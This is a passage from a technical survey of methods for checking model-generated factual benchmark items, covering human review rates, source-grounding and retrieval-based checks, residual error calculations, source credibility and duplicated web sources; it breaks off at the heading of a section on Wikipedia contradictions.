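| Source | Generating model | What people checked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhlgay and colleagues | InstructGPT, with filters | The sentence is false | 97.5–98.3% |
| Scirè and colleagues | GPT-4 | The altered claim contradicts the original | 98.55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | The answer is false, plausible and correctly tagged | 57–58% |
| Bai and colleagues (training data) | GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The inserted error is valid | 95% |

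A builder who skips the human check might therefore publish a set without knowing whether 2% or 40% of its false items are faulty, because the generated sentences look fluent either way. Reviewing even 100 items would distinguish the two cases.

A stronger model probably helps, but each project used different material and criteria, so we can't tell from their figures by how much. Bai and colleagues found that two models with about 8 billion parameters struggled to produce the structured errors the project needed. The type of fact may matter as much as the model. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) used models as old as GPT-3.5, yet it reports that 99% of the sentences meant to be false were false in a manual check. The task there was simple, such as changing a person's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. A person has only one birthplace, so any other country makes the sentence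 false.

*Encyclo-K* (2025) describes instructing DeepSeek-R1 to write highly deceptive false statements, which makes the test harder. But the subtler the change to a true statement, the greater the risk that it is still true.

Newer models can do some of the reviewing. *FaithformBench* (2026) used three models to judge altered steps in mathematical arguments and estimated from their judgments that 2.2% of the alterations had failed. Human judgments agreed with those of GPT-5.2 in 95.9% of the cases compared, and GPT-5.2 was stricter in seven of the nine disagreements. These results are encouraging, but checking a claim about the world may require outside evidence, whereas a reviewer can often tell whether a mathematical step is valid from the argument alone.

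Models may also make different mistakes from people, so people wrote every error in BUMP, a 2023 dataset. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) found less of a difference. Evaluators compared answers altered by a model with answers altered by an expert and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. The comparison used only 20 questions and measured the quality of the alterations, not how often they were false.

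Faulty items may also be concentrated among the hardest ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserted flaws into descriptions of machine-learning experiments and had people with graduate training review them. The reviewers confirmed 82 of the 88 items (93%) that at least two of three leading models had answered correctly, but a much lower share of the items that the models had missed. Benchmark builders who skip human review and keep only the items that models get wrong could therefore end up with a higher share of faulty items than the generating model produced.

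## Checking an item against the text it was made from

Builders who can't have people review every item often have a language model or a simple program do it. The text an item came from is the easiest evidence to check against, because the builder already has it. A check can test whether the text supports the gold answer, whether it answers the question at all, whether other answers would also be correct, or whether the question makes sense without the text. These checks work from different material, so they miss different faults.

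### Support for the answer

IRB, the program by Do and colleagues, checks that each claim is grounded in a source before turning it into a question. The checking model receives the claim and the text of one document cited in the claim's Wikipedia footnote. It is told to accept only what the document explicitly states, without inference, and it returns "Grounded" or "Not Grounded" with no explanation. The program repeats the check for every document in the footnote, and the claim passes if at least one supports it.

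Do and colleagues found that a "non-negligible portion" of the claims had no support in the text the program had retrieved, even though a Wikipedia editor had chosen each of these documents as evidence. The editors were rarely at fault. Some websites had gone offline, some pages had loaded only part of their text, and some evidence was in video or audio, which the program can't read. A "Not Grounded" verdict therefore often means that the evidence was unavailable, and is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Dropping these claims doesn't make the benchmark less accurate, but it probably leaves fewer questions about facts from broadcasts and old web pages.

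The check can also reject correct claims whose evidence is available. If one document names the winner of a prize and another gives the year, neither document alone supports a claim that combines the two facts. A model may also have added details from the Wikipedia article that the cited document does not contain.

The ban on inference is still useful, because a model may approve a claim from memory. Bang and colleagues saw signs of this in the part of HalluLens that tests long answers, where a program searches Wikipedia for passages about a claim and a model judges whether they support it. In 6.8% of 500 claims that people checked, the search had missed the relevant evidence but the verdict was right. One example was the claim that human hair consists of keratin, which the model probably knew. A model that relies on memory could also approve a common misconception.

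IRB's later coverage check counts how many of a claim's words appear in the knowledge graph. It needs no model, but it gives every word equal weight. If a 20-word claim loses only the word "not", coverage is still 95%, but the meaning is reversed.

### Quotations as evidence

Another approach is to make the writing model quote its evidence. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe a program that builds a benchmark from any documents a user supplies. The writing model receives a section of a document and a summary of the whole, and returns a question, an answer and one or more exact quotations from the section. The program then searches the section for each quotation and scores the best match:

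match(*c*) = max over *s* of 2 · *M*(*c*, *s*) / (|*c*| + |*s*|)

Here *c* is the quotation, *s* is a stretch of the source, *M*(*c*, *s*) is the number of matching characters, and |*c*| and |*s*| are the lengths of *c* and *s*. An exact copy scores 1. The program averages the scores of an item's quotations and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85.

The threshold allows small differences, such as in punctuation, but also lets some errors through. A 60-character quotation with one wrong digit in a year scores about 0.98 and passes. An item with two exact quotations and a third that scores only 0.6 also passes, because its average is 0.87.

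The check can expose invented quotations with very little computation, but a larger limitation is that the program never compares the quotation with the answer, so a real quotation may not support the answer. For example, if a question asks who won an election and the gold answer names the loser, a sentence copied from the source that mentions both candidates would still pass.

Checking whether the text supports an item takes a further judgment. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, uses a model for this. The model receives the question, one claim from the answer and the quotation. It may use the question to work out which patients the claim is about, but only the quotation counts as evidence. If the quotation contradicts any point in the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the quotation supports everything else. If the choice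 between two verdicts is unclear, the model must choose the less favourable one.

Shashidhar and colleagues had three people review each of 2,000 YourBench questions. On average, about 85% of the questions that had passed the filters were valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text. The share was 96% for questions written by o3-mini and 81% for those written by Qwen2.5 32B, but o3-mini's questions were also the least varied. The criteria did not directly cover whether the gold answer was right, so the share of fully sound items may be lower.

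### Answering the question again

HalluLens checks whether a question can be answered from its source text by having a model try to answer it. Llama-3.1-70B first writes a question about a random section of a Wikipedia article. In a separate request, it receives the question and the same section, and returns either an answer or the word "unanswerable". If it returns "unanswerable", the model writes a new question. If the answer is longer than ten words, the program discards the question. Otherwise, the answer becomes the gold answer.

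This procedure improves on writing the question and answer together because the model has to answer the finished question as worded. A model that writes both at once may supply the intended answer even if the question is worded badly. In this procedure, though, the same model still does both jobs, so it may misread the section the same way twice. The second request also produces only one answer, so it won't reveal that another would be equally correct. The writing instructions require a question to have only one answer, but no separate step tests this.

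Human annotators reviewed 250 of the items and judged 97.2% of the gold answers correct. Of the other seven answers, two were partly correct and five were probably ones the annotators couldn't verify. The annotators used only the section each question came from, so the figure measures agreement with Wikipedia.

### Faithfulness and relevance scores

FactQA is a set of short questions that the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) periodically regenerates from Wikipedia pages on 24 topics. Two of its filters score how well an answer fits the source passage and the question. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced these scores to evaluate systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Neither score requires a human-written reference answer.

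The first score is faithfulness. A model splits the answer into short statements, then receives the passage and decides whether it supports each one. The score is

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| is the number that the passage supports, according to the model. If an answer says that a bridge opened in 1932 and was the longest in the world, but the passage confirms only the date, the score is 0.5.

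The second score is answer relevance. A model receives only the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. A program converts these questions and the original into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averages their similarity:

*AR* = (1/*n*) · Σ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

Here *q* is the original question, *q*ᵢ is one of the generated questions, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for questions with similar meanings. Incomplete or off-topic answers should score low. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would score high as an answer to a question about Australia's capital.

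Faithfulness and relevance scores are not well suited to short answers. An answer such as "1932" contains only one statement, so its faithfulness score can only be 0 or 1. Its relevance score may be low even if the answer is correct, because a model can't reconstruct the question from "1932" alone. Expanding the answer into a full sentence before scoring it would avoid this problem.

Es and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments on questions from 50 Wikipedia pages. In each case, the annotators chose between two answers. The faithfulness score matched their choice in 95% of cases and the relevance score in 78%. For faithfulness, ChatGPT had written one answer with the passage and the other without it. Filtering requires deciding whether a single item is good enough to keep, which is harder than choosing the better of two such answers.

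### More than one correct answer

IRB's "answerability check", unlike the one in HalluLens, tests whether a question has a single answer. The model receives the question without the source or the gold answer and classifies it as "Single" or "Multiple".

The model's instructions include several examples. A question about who finished eighth in "a specific tournament" in Birmingham is labeled "Multiple" because the tournament may have taken place in several years. A question about the book that Dayna Bowen Matthew published in 2015 on implicit bias and health is labeled "Single". A question describing a person who earned a doctorate in biblical theology at Freiburg after studying there from 1999 to 2005 is labeled "Multiple" despite its detail, because several people could fit the description.

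Leaving out the source makes sense here because a question can seem to have only one answer when the text mentions only one. But the model then has to rely on its general knowledge and the question's wording. The question about when Zhu Qizhen took the throne would probably pass unless the model had learned that he did so twice. Under the instructions, words like "oldest" and "first" also count as signs of a unique answer, although two people can share a record. Questions with several answers may be uncommon in IRB, where reviewers found only one in a sample of 200.

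### Questions that need their source

For *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write 48,604 questions from industrial standards, research papers and textbooks. Automatic checks then removed 3,100 of the questions. One of the checks, for traceability, used keywords and similarity of meaning to confirm that each answer could come from its source text.

Two experts independently reviewed each of the 45,504 questions that had passed, and an objection from either was enough to remove a question. They removed another 2,222, or 4.9%. Of these, 745 were impossible to answer without the source document. The traceability check was unlikely to find those 745 because their answers were in the source.

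A check that withholds the source is more likely to catch these questions. IRB's uniqueness check can catch some of them, though it has a different purpose. The question about the Birmingham tournament, for example, has several possible answers only because it doesn't name the tournament or the year.

### The errors that remain

The share of wrong items that survive a check depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *b* the probability that the check passes a wrong item, and *s* the probability that it passes a sound one. Wrong items that pass make up a share *eb* of all drafts, and sound items that pass make up (1 − *e*)*s*. The residual error rate is therefore

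*r* = *eb* / (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that *e* is 15%, *b* is 30% and *s* is 90%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 150 are wrong, and 45 of those pass. Of the 850 sound drafts, 765 pass. The finished benchmark has 810 items, and 45 of them, or 5.6%, are wrong.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of wrong items to sound ones:

*r* / (1 − *r*) = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) · (*b* / *s*)

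The check multiplies the odds by *b*/*s*, which is one third in the example. A second check with the same values would divide the odds by three again and leave 1.9% of items wrong, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If both checks pass the same wrong items, the second removes no more of them. Two checks by the same model probably fall between these two cases.

### How well models judge support

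Published accuracy scores for checking models often combine *b* and *s* into one number. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes LLM-AggreFact, a widely used test, as a collection of eleven datasets of claims and documents with human labels. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, or (*s* + 1 − *b*) / 2.

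The check in the example above has a balanced accuracy of 80%. A stricter check that passes 70% of sound items and 10% of wrong ones has the same balanced accuracy, but 2.5% of the items it passes would be wrong, instead of 5.6%. A builder therefore needs to know *b* and *s* separately.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs, each made up of a claim and the web page it cited. They had deliberately introduced errors into the claim or citation in about 60% of the pairs. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that calls it infinite. Six models labelled the pairs, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the disagreements. The cited page supported the claim in 18.4% of pairs.

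The main measure was F1, which is high when a model accepts most of the supported claims and few others. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error, so the more expensive models were not clearly better. The paper also gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Approximate values of *s* and *b* can be calculated from F1, kappa and the share of supported claims. The last column of the table applies these values to a set of drafts in which 15% are wrong.

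| Checking model | F1 | Supported claims accepted (*s*) | Unsupported claims accepted (*b*) | Items still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 81% | 14% | about 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 55% | 2% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 68% | 3% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini accepts about seven times as many unsupported claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejects nearly half of the supported ones. The stricter model is probably the better choice for a builder who can easily generate new questions. However, it may be more likely to accept claims that closely follow the wording of the source, which could make the benchmark easier or less varied.

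The figures in the last column are probably better than they would be for real drafts. Some of the test claims cited irrelevant pages, which made them easy to reject. A model that writes questions from a passage tends to make subtler mistakes, such as leaving out a condition. The six labelling models disagreed about whether the cited page supported the claim in 115 of the 624 pairs, and on those pairs each model matched the final human label only 43% to 67% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the labelling models, which may have helped its score.

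Bang and colleagues found lower accuracy when a program also had to find the evidence. Their checker for long answers agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of 500 claims. Its search found no relevant evidence for 15.4% of the claims, so some errors came from the search rather than from misjudging the evidence. Checking an item against the passage it came from avoids these search failures.

Models also have trouble telling a contradiction from an omission. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a model, had an expert review 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia. The expert and the checking model disagreed most often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. To reduce these mistakes, the program changes a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if the model's explanation contains a phrase like "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of "refuted" verdicts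 this way. The distinction matters mainly for statements labelled false, since a builder would reject a question and its answer whether the text contradicted the answer or didn't mention it.

The *LLMpedia* review also found that many of the checking model's mistakes cancelled each other out. The expert's total of supported claims differed from the model's by only 4, out of 33. Such a model can therefore estimate an overall error rate reasonably well, but a builder who uses it to filter items will still keep some wrong ones and discard some good ones.

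The benchmarks used to test checking models also contain label errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) drew examples from 14 of these benchmarks and found that wrong and ambiguous labels can strongly affect how the models rank, so small differences between models may reflect faults in the benchmark. Large models given a few worked examples were among the best checkers.

### When the source is wrong

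All of these checks test whether an item agrees with its source, so even a perfect check would pass a question written from the Wikipedia table that gives the wrong date for the Duke of Châtellerault's title.

For items like this, *b* equals *s* in the formula, because the check can't distinguish them from sound ones. Adding more checks of this kind doesn't change the odds. If 10 of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example had been wrong for this reason instead of sound, about 9 would have passed, the same 90% rate as for sound items.

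## Checking an item against separately retrieved sources

A retrieval-based check runs a new search for documents that can reveal errors in an item's original source. For example, a Wikipedia table wrongly dates the title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, and only another document can show that the correct year is 1515.

### From query to verdict

The check starts with a query, which may include the proposed answer. A search for the title together with "1492" may favour pages that repeat the wrong date, while a search for the question alone doesn't specify an answer. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put the whole claim in the query. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Nigeria have a population of 45 million at the time of independence?", and a program sent it to Google.

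The program then selects documents. Ge and colleagues kept the first ten pages for each query. The systems they tested split these pages into passages, ranked the passages by relevance and gave only the top ones to a language model. Some systems also consider each source's credibility, but many do not.

Finally, a model or a person compares the answers in the selected passages with the gold answer. If they match, the builder keeps the item. If good evidence supports a different answer, the builder can correct the item. If the evidence is missing or remains contradictory, the safest choice is to discard the item.

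Any of these steps can fail, but the comparison may cause more errors than the search. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Of 62 errors on such claims, 56 occurred when the model had all of that evidence. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy. However, the evidence came from prepared collections, where it was easy to find. Repeated searching may be more useful on the open web, and *SAGE* (2025) describes it as more reliable than a single search in ambiguous cases.

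Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a well-known early system of this kind, in 2024 to check long replies from language models rather than benchmark items. SAFE splits a reply into individual facts, searches Google for each one and judges whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's ratings matched those of human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, and SAFE was right in 76 of 100 disagreements the researchers examined.

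The researchers called this performance "superhuman". BTW Media's *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system SAFE* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not an expert fact-checker. The figures are consistent with his objection. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all facts, which is a low standard to beat.

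*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that SAFE's five searches per fact often returned duplicates, and that Google's short snippets often lacked context. A method that looked at Wikipedia first and made one search per fact agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

### Discarding items when sources conflict

Chinese SimpleQA (He et al.) combines a retrieval-based check with a full human review and reports how many items remained after each stage.

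| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes questions and answers | 10,000 |
| Difficulty filter | about 6,310 |
| Written criteria and retrieval-based check | about 3,470 |
| Human review | about 3,000 |

The difficulty filter removed questions that four strong models all answered correctly. GPT-4o then checked the remaining items against written criteria. Its instructions say to reject, for example, a question about where the martial artist Gao Yisheng came from, because the answer could be a city or a province. The instructions are not entirely consistent, because they rule out answers with more than one entity but approve a question that asks which two cities an expressway connects with Wuhan.

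For the retrieval-based check, a program collected results from Google and Bing. GPT-4o had to reject an item if the results did not confirm the answer or if any of them contradicted it. The rule does not mention source credibility. It would catch the wrong date for the dukedom if one result gave 1515, but it would also reject a correct date if one website had it wrong.

Such a strict rule makes sense for a builder with thousands of spare draft items. But it tends to remove facts that websites often get wrong, and a benchmark may need some of those to test whether models repeat common errors.

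The written criteria and the retrieval-based check together removed 2,840 items, or 45% of those that had passed the difficulty filter. He and colleagues do not report how many items each removed, so the contribution of the retrieval-based check is unknown.

Two people then reviewed each remaining item independently. If either thought it broke the criteria, the item was discarded. Otherwise, both searched for the answer, and each supplied at least two supporting web addresses from authoritative sources such as Wikipedia or the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike. A third person settled any disagreement. The item was kept only if the final human answer fully matched the generated one.

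The reviewers removed about 470 of the 3,470 items that had passed the automated checks, or between 13% and 14%. The share of wrong gold answers could be lower, because some rejected items probably had a true answer but an ambiguous question, and the reviewers may have removed some sound items by mistake. It could also be higher, because the reviewers may have missed some wrong answers by relying on the same faulty page. The difficulty filter also affects the removal rate, because it had already removed many sound but easy items.

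The figure does show that the automated checks alone did not meet the builders' own standard. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But He and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o to write and check the items, so any factual error the model had learned could have affected both steps.

### Correcting provisional answers

Cheng and colleagues built FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite that tests what models know without search. Its 2,104 questions reflect topics that many users ask about, though the builders chose the less common of these topics. Some questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". The questions did not come with a source text, so the builders had to find both an answer and the evidence for it.

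Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and gave each question a silver answer. The builders kept a question only if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported this answer. They then removed every question that any of five open-weight models could answer from memory. This step counted an answer as correct if it matched the silver answer, so a mistake by Gemini could make an easy question look difficult.

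Three human annotators then checked each remaining item. They received the question, the silver answer and a web address, with instructions to look beyond that one page. They were to mark an answer as inaccurate in any of three situations:

- Reliable sources contradicted it.
- They could find no support for it.
- Sources disagreed about it.

They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer, and without one the item was disqualified.

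Unlike the reviewers of Chinese SimpleQA, these annotators could propose a small change to the question, answer or web address if it would fix the problem without changing what the user wanted to know. Another annotator then finalised the item or rejected it. This step is important because a corrected answer is a new claim that not all of the first three annotators have checked.

Repair saves questions that users care about, but the annotators saw the silver answer before they searched, so they may have stopped at the first page that agreed with it. The two reviewers of Chinese SimpleQA were less likely to do this because they had to formulate their own answers. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many silver answers the annotators corrected, so the accuracy of Gemini's answers before the human check is unclear.

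Some weak items may have passed all these checks. One published question is "cristian mijares record", and the gold answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer, and the question gives no date, so the answer would become wrong if he fought again.

### Reconciling sources for human-written questions

A retrieval-based check works just as well on questions written by people. Each question in the original SimpleQA came with at least two web addresses, supplied by different people. When Haas and colleagues prepared SimpleQA Verified, they compared these pages with answers from several models that could search the web. They treated numeric answers separately.

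For names, places and dates, they removed a question if it was clearly ambiguous or if the sources supported different answers. Where possible, they corrected the answer or the web address instead. This step reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,117.

For numeric answers, a model with a calculator-like programming tool checked whether all the sources were within 5% of the gold answer. Another 44 questions failed, which left 1,073. A percentage margin is stricter for small counts than for large ones. One question asks how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season. The gold answer is 25, so a source that gave 24 or 26 would be within 5%. For counts below 20, a difference of one is more than 5%, so the sources have to match the gold answer exactly.

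The margin can also be too wide. The gold answer for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738 degrees. A 5% margin is about 1.7 degrees, or roughly 180 kilometres at that latitude, so a source could place the city that far from its actual position and still pass. Haas and colleagues therefore used a narrower range to grade replies to this question. The published item accepts only values between 33.7586 and 33.8022, all within 0.1% of the gold answer.

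Haas and colleagues also found that some of the original web addresses were invalid or irrelevant, including one that led to an NFT (a digital collectible). A citation supplied by a person does not guarantee that anyone can still verify the answer. Some gold answers were not precise enough for the question or too precise, such as a full date where the question asked only for the month and year. Haas and colleagues used the sources to correct these answers.

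### Rechecking suspicious answers

Searching for evidence on every item can be expensive, so an auditor may first look for items that are likely to be wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, did this in September 2026 for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They flagged 1,140 questions as suspicious because at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer, which differed from the gold answer.

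GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them, using searches restricted to two tiers of approved sources. The first tier included official vulnerability databases, technical standards and publications from US government agencies. The second included security notices from software vendors. If the tiers conflicted, the first took precedence. GPT-5.4 could return "uncertain" when the evidence was insufficient or a conflict remained.

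| Verdict | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| Gold answer wrong, models' answer right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

In one published case, the gold answer for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data is 60 bytes. The technical standard defines total length as header plus data, so the correct answer is 52 bytes.

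Berriche and colleagues selected the items because they looked suspicious, so the 23.8% is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. The table also shows 653 cases in which at least half of the models agreed on a different answer but the gold answer was right. Replacing gold answers with the majority answer would therefore have introduced far more errors than it corrected.

Two people reviewed a sample of 50 verdicts and upheld 46. Of the remaining four, two were mistakes by GPT-5.4, and the cited evidence was not enough to decide the other two. With a sample this small, the true share of sound verdicts could plausibly be between 81% and 97%.

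Two of the published cases show how much judgment a verdict can require. In one, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database gives two official severity ratings for the same software flaw. The database's own rating matches the gold answer, while a lower one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA matches the models' answer. GPT-5.4 marked the gold answer wrong because the description of the flaw mentioned only a loss of service, which fits the lower rating. That verdict is reasonable, but "uncertain" would also have been defensible because both ratings come from first-tier sources.

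The other case is a multiple-answer question whose gold answer is A and D. GPT-5.4 concluded that this answer was missing at least one option, but the passage it quoted supports option A, which the answer already includes.

### Scoring the credibility of sources

Many retrieval-based checks don't explicitly measure how credible their sources are. GPT-4o had no instruction to weigh sources when it checked Chinese SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues found that the websites appearing most often among their references were mainly established encyclopedias, but they did not score individual pages. The two tiers in the cybersecurity audit are a simple form of scoring, and they work because that field has official records for many of its facts. History and entertainment have fewer such records.

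Ge and colleagues developed a more general method. They first look up a source on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers rate the factual reliability of news outlets. If the site hasn't rated the source, a language model searches for information about the publisher and its record of misinformation, and writes a short description. Another model converts the description into a credibility score between 0 and 1.

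A program can use this information in three ways. It can remove documents from unreliable sources before ranking, it can show the descriptions to the model that makes the final judgment, or it can add the credibility score to a passage's relevance score:

*s* = *s*_rel + β · *s*_cred

Here *s*_rel is the passage's relevance, *s*_cred is the credibility of its source, and β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose a passage from a gossip site has a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.2, while one from a reference work has 0.6 and 0.9. The gossip site's passage ranks first when β is 0. Raising β to 0.5 puts the reference work's passage first, with a score of 1.05 against 0.9.

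Ge and colleagues tested these methods on claims for which Google had returned conflicting evidence. GPT-4 found such conflicts for 611 of 3,180 claims from fact-checking datasets, and human annotators confirmed 287 of them. Verdicts were more accurate when the methods used credibility information well. Conflicts are probably less common for ordinary benchmark questions, which rarely concern disputed news.

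People are not necessarily better at judging sources. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also rated about 70% of a group of misleading sources as trustworthy. Human reviewers who are asked to use "reliable sources" may therefore need a list or a rating to consult.

A score for a whole outlet is also a crude measure. Wikipedia is a good source overall, but one of its tables of dukes may still be unreliable. A local newspaper with a low rating may be the best source for the opening date of a nearby bridge.

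In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts from invented sources. Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when two social media accounts gave the same answer in separate tables, all the models favoured that answer over a government agency's. They did the same when a single account appeared twice.

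Repeating one account gave the answer no additional support, yet it shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points. When Schuster and colleagues instead listed two accounts above a single copy of the table, the average shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore their original preferences.

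### When several pages copy one source

Agreement between web pages can be misleading because pages often copy each other. If three genealogy websites copied the incorrect date of 1492 from Wikipedia, a search could return four pages that agree but provide only one piece of evidence. A check that counted pages would assign more confidence to that date than to a correct date found on a single specialist website.

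*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the articles in the collection and therefore many of the copies. In a labelled sample of matches, the most common reasons were that both outlets had used the same news agency story or had the same owner.

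They then tested whether copies influence language models. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so prior knowledge could not help them. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
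| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report made the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, far more likely to accept a false claim. Telling them that all the reports came from the same wire story made no significant difference. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used this information, but it accepted every false claim when the reports were worded differently and it wasn't told they shared a source. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were not detecting the truth in some other way.

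The effect was smaller for facts the models had already learned. For example, three copies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims about such facts from 6% to 16%. But benchmark builders often choose obscure facts, which a model checking them is less likely to have learned.

A program can remove near-copies before the sources are given to the model. In a test that inserted claims into real articles, giving phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from at least 57% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. The program found copies by comparing their wording, so it detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. As more websites publish text rewritten by AI, this method will probably miss more copies.

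A better approach is to ask where each page got its information, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the "evidence root". Two newspapers that quote the same press release share a root, but separate measurements or interviews each have their own. Identical figures, shared quotations and references to the same original report suggest a common root. For the dukedom, a useful second source would be a historian who had consulted the royal grant, not another website with a list of dukes.

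It is often hard to establish where a web page got an answer, because many pages don't cite their sources. Chinese SimpleQA requires each reviewer to supply two web addresses, which ensures that the answer appears on at least two pages, but both could have copied it from the same place.

### How much a second check adds

In the hypothetical example from the previous section, 45 of the 810 items that passed the first check were wrong, or 5.6%. An equally good second check would reduce this error rate to 1.9% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but would leave it at 5.6% if it made the same mistakes.

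A case in between is more realistic. Suppose that 15 of the 45 wrong items contain an error that has spread across the web, so every search appears to confirm them. The second check then catches 70% of the other 30 and leaves 9. That makes 24 wrong items among the about 713 that pass, or 3.4%. More searches of the same kind can't remove the 15 items, but each would reject some correct items.

The same problem arises when several models vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model judges made the same errors. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

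*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges, the result is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, as Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Choosing different models helps, but perhaps less than benchmark builders hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models that shared a developer or underlying design, and also among more accurate models. The most accurate checkers may therefore be among the least independent of each other.

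Human reviewers can share errors too. For FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if all three raters judged its answer to be correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. If each rater independently missed 20% of wrong answers, only 0.8% would get past all three. But the raters used Google to check the answers, and if all three relied on the same top result, the share could be close to 20%. Giving each rater a different search engine or type of source could reduce this risk.

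### Answers that Wikipedia cannot confirm

Requiring confirmation from one trusted source avoids some of these problems, but it rejects facts that the source doesn't cover. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) give an idea of how many by searching FineWiki, a collection of about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, for the answers to the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions.

| Result | Questions |
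|---|---|
| Article found, and the answer is in it | 555 |
| Article found, but the answer is not in it | 221 |
| No article found | 224 |

Wang and colleagues therefore could not confirm 445 of the answers (44.5%) using FineWiki. These answers may still be correct, since SimpleQA's writers could use other websites and Haas and colleagues had already reconciled the sources. Some may also be in a different Wikipedia article from the one Wang and colleagues examined, or in a part of that article that FineWiki does not include.

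SimpleQA Verified favours obscure facts, so Wikipedia would probably confirm the answers to a larger share of ordinary questions. But a check that accepted only answers found in the matching FineWiki article would reject nearly half of the items in a benchmark like this one, and most of those items are probably sound. In the residual error formula, *s*, the share of sound items that pass, would be little more than half.

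The Wikipedia requirement in FACTS Parametric has the same drawback. A builder who wants to cover less familiar facts needs other sources, and some of those facts may appear in only one source.

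## Errors, contradictions and outdated facts in Wikipedia

Many benchmarks take their gold answers from Wikipedia, and some builders also use it to confirm answers from elsewhere. A mistake in an article can therefore get past both steps. Measuring how many of Wikipedia's statements are false would take a large random sample of statements and independent evidence about each. Contradictions are easier to study because the evidence is inside Wikipedia.

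### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

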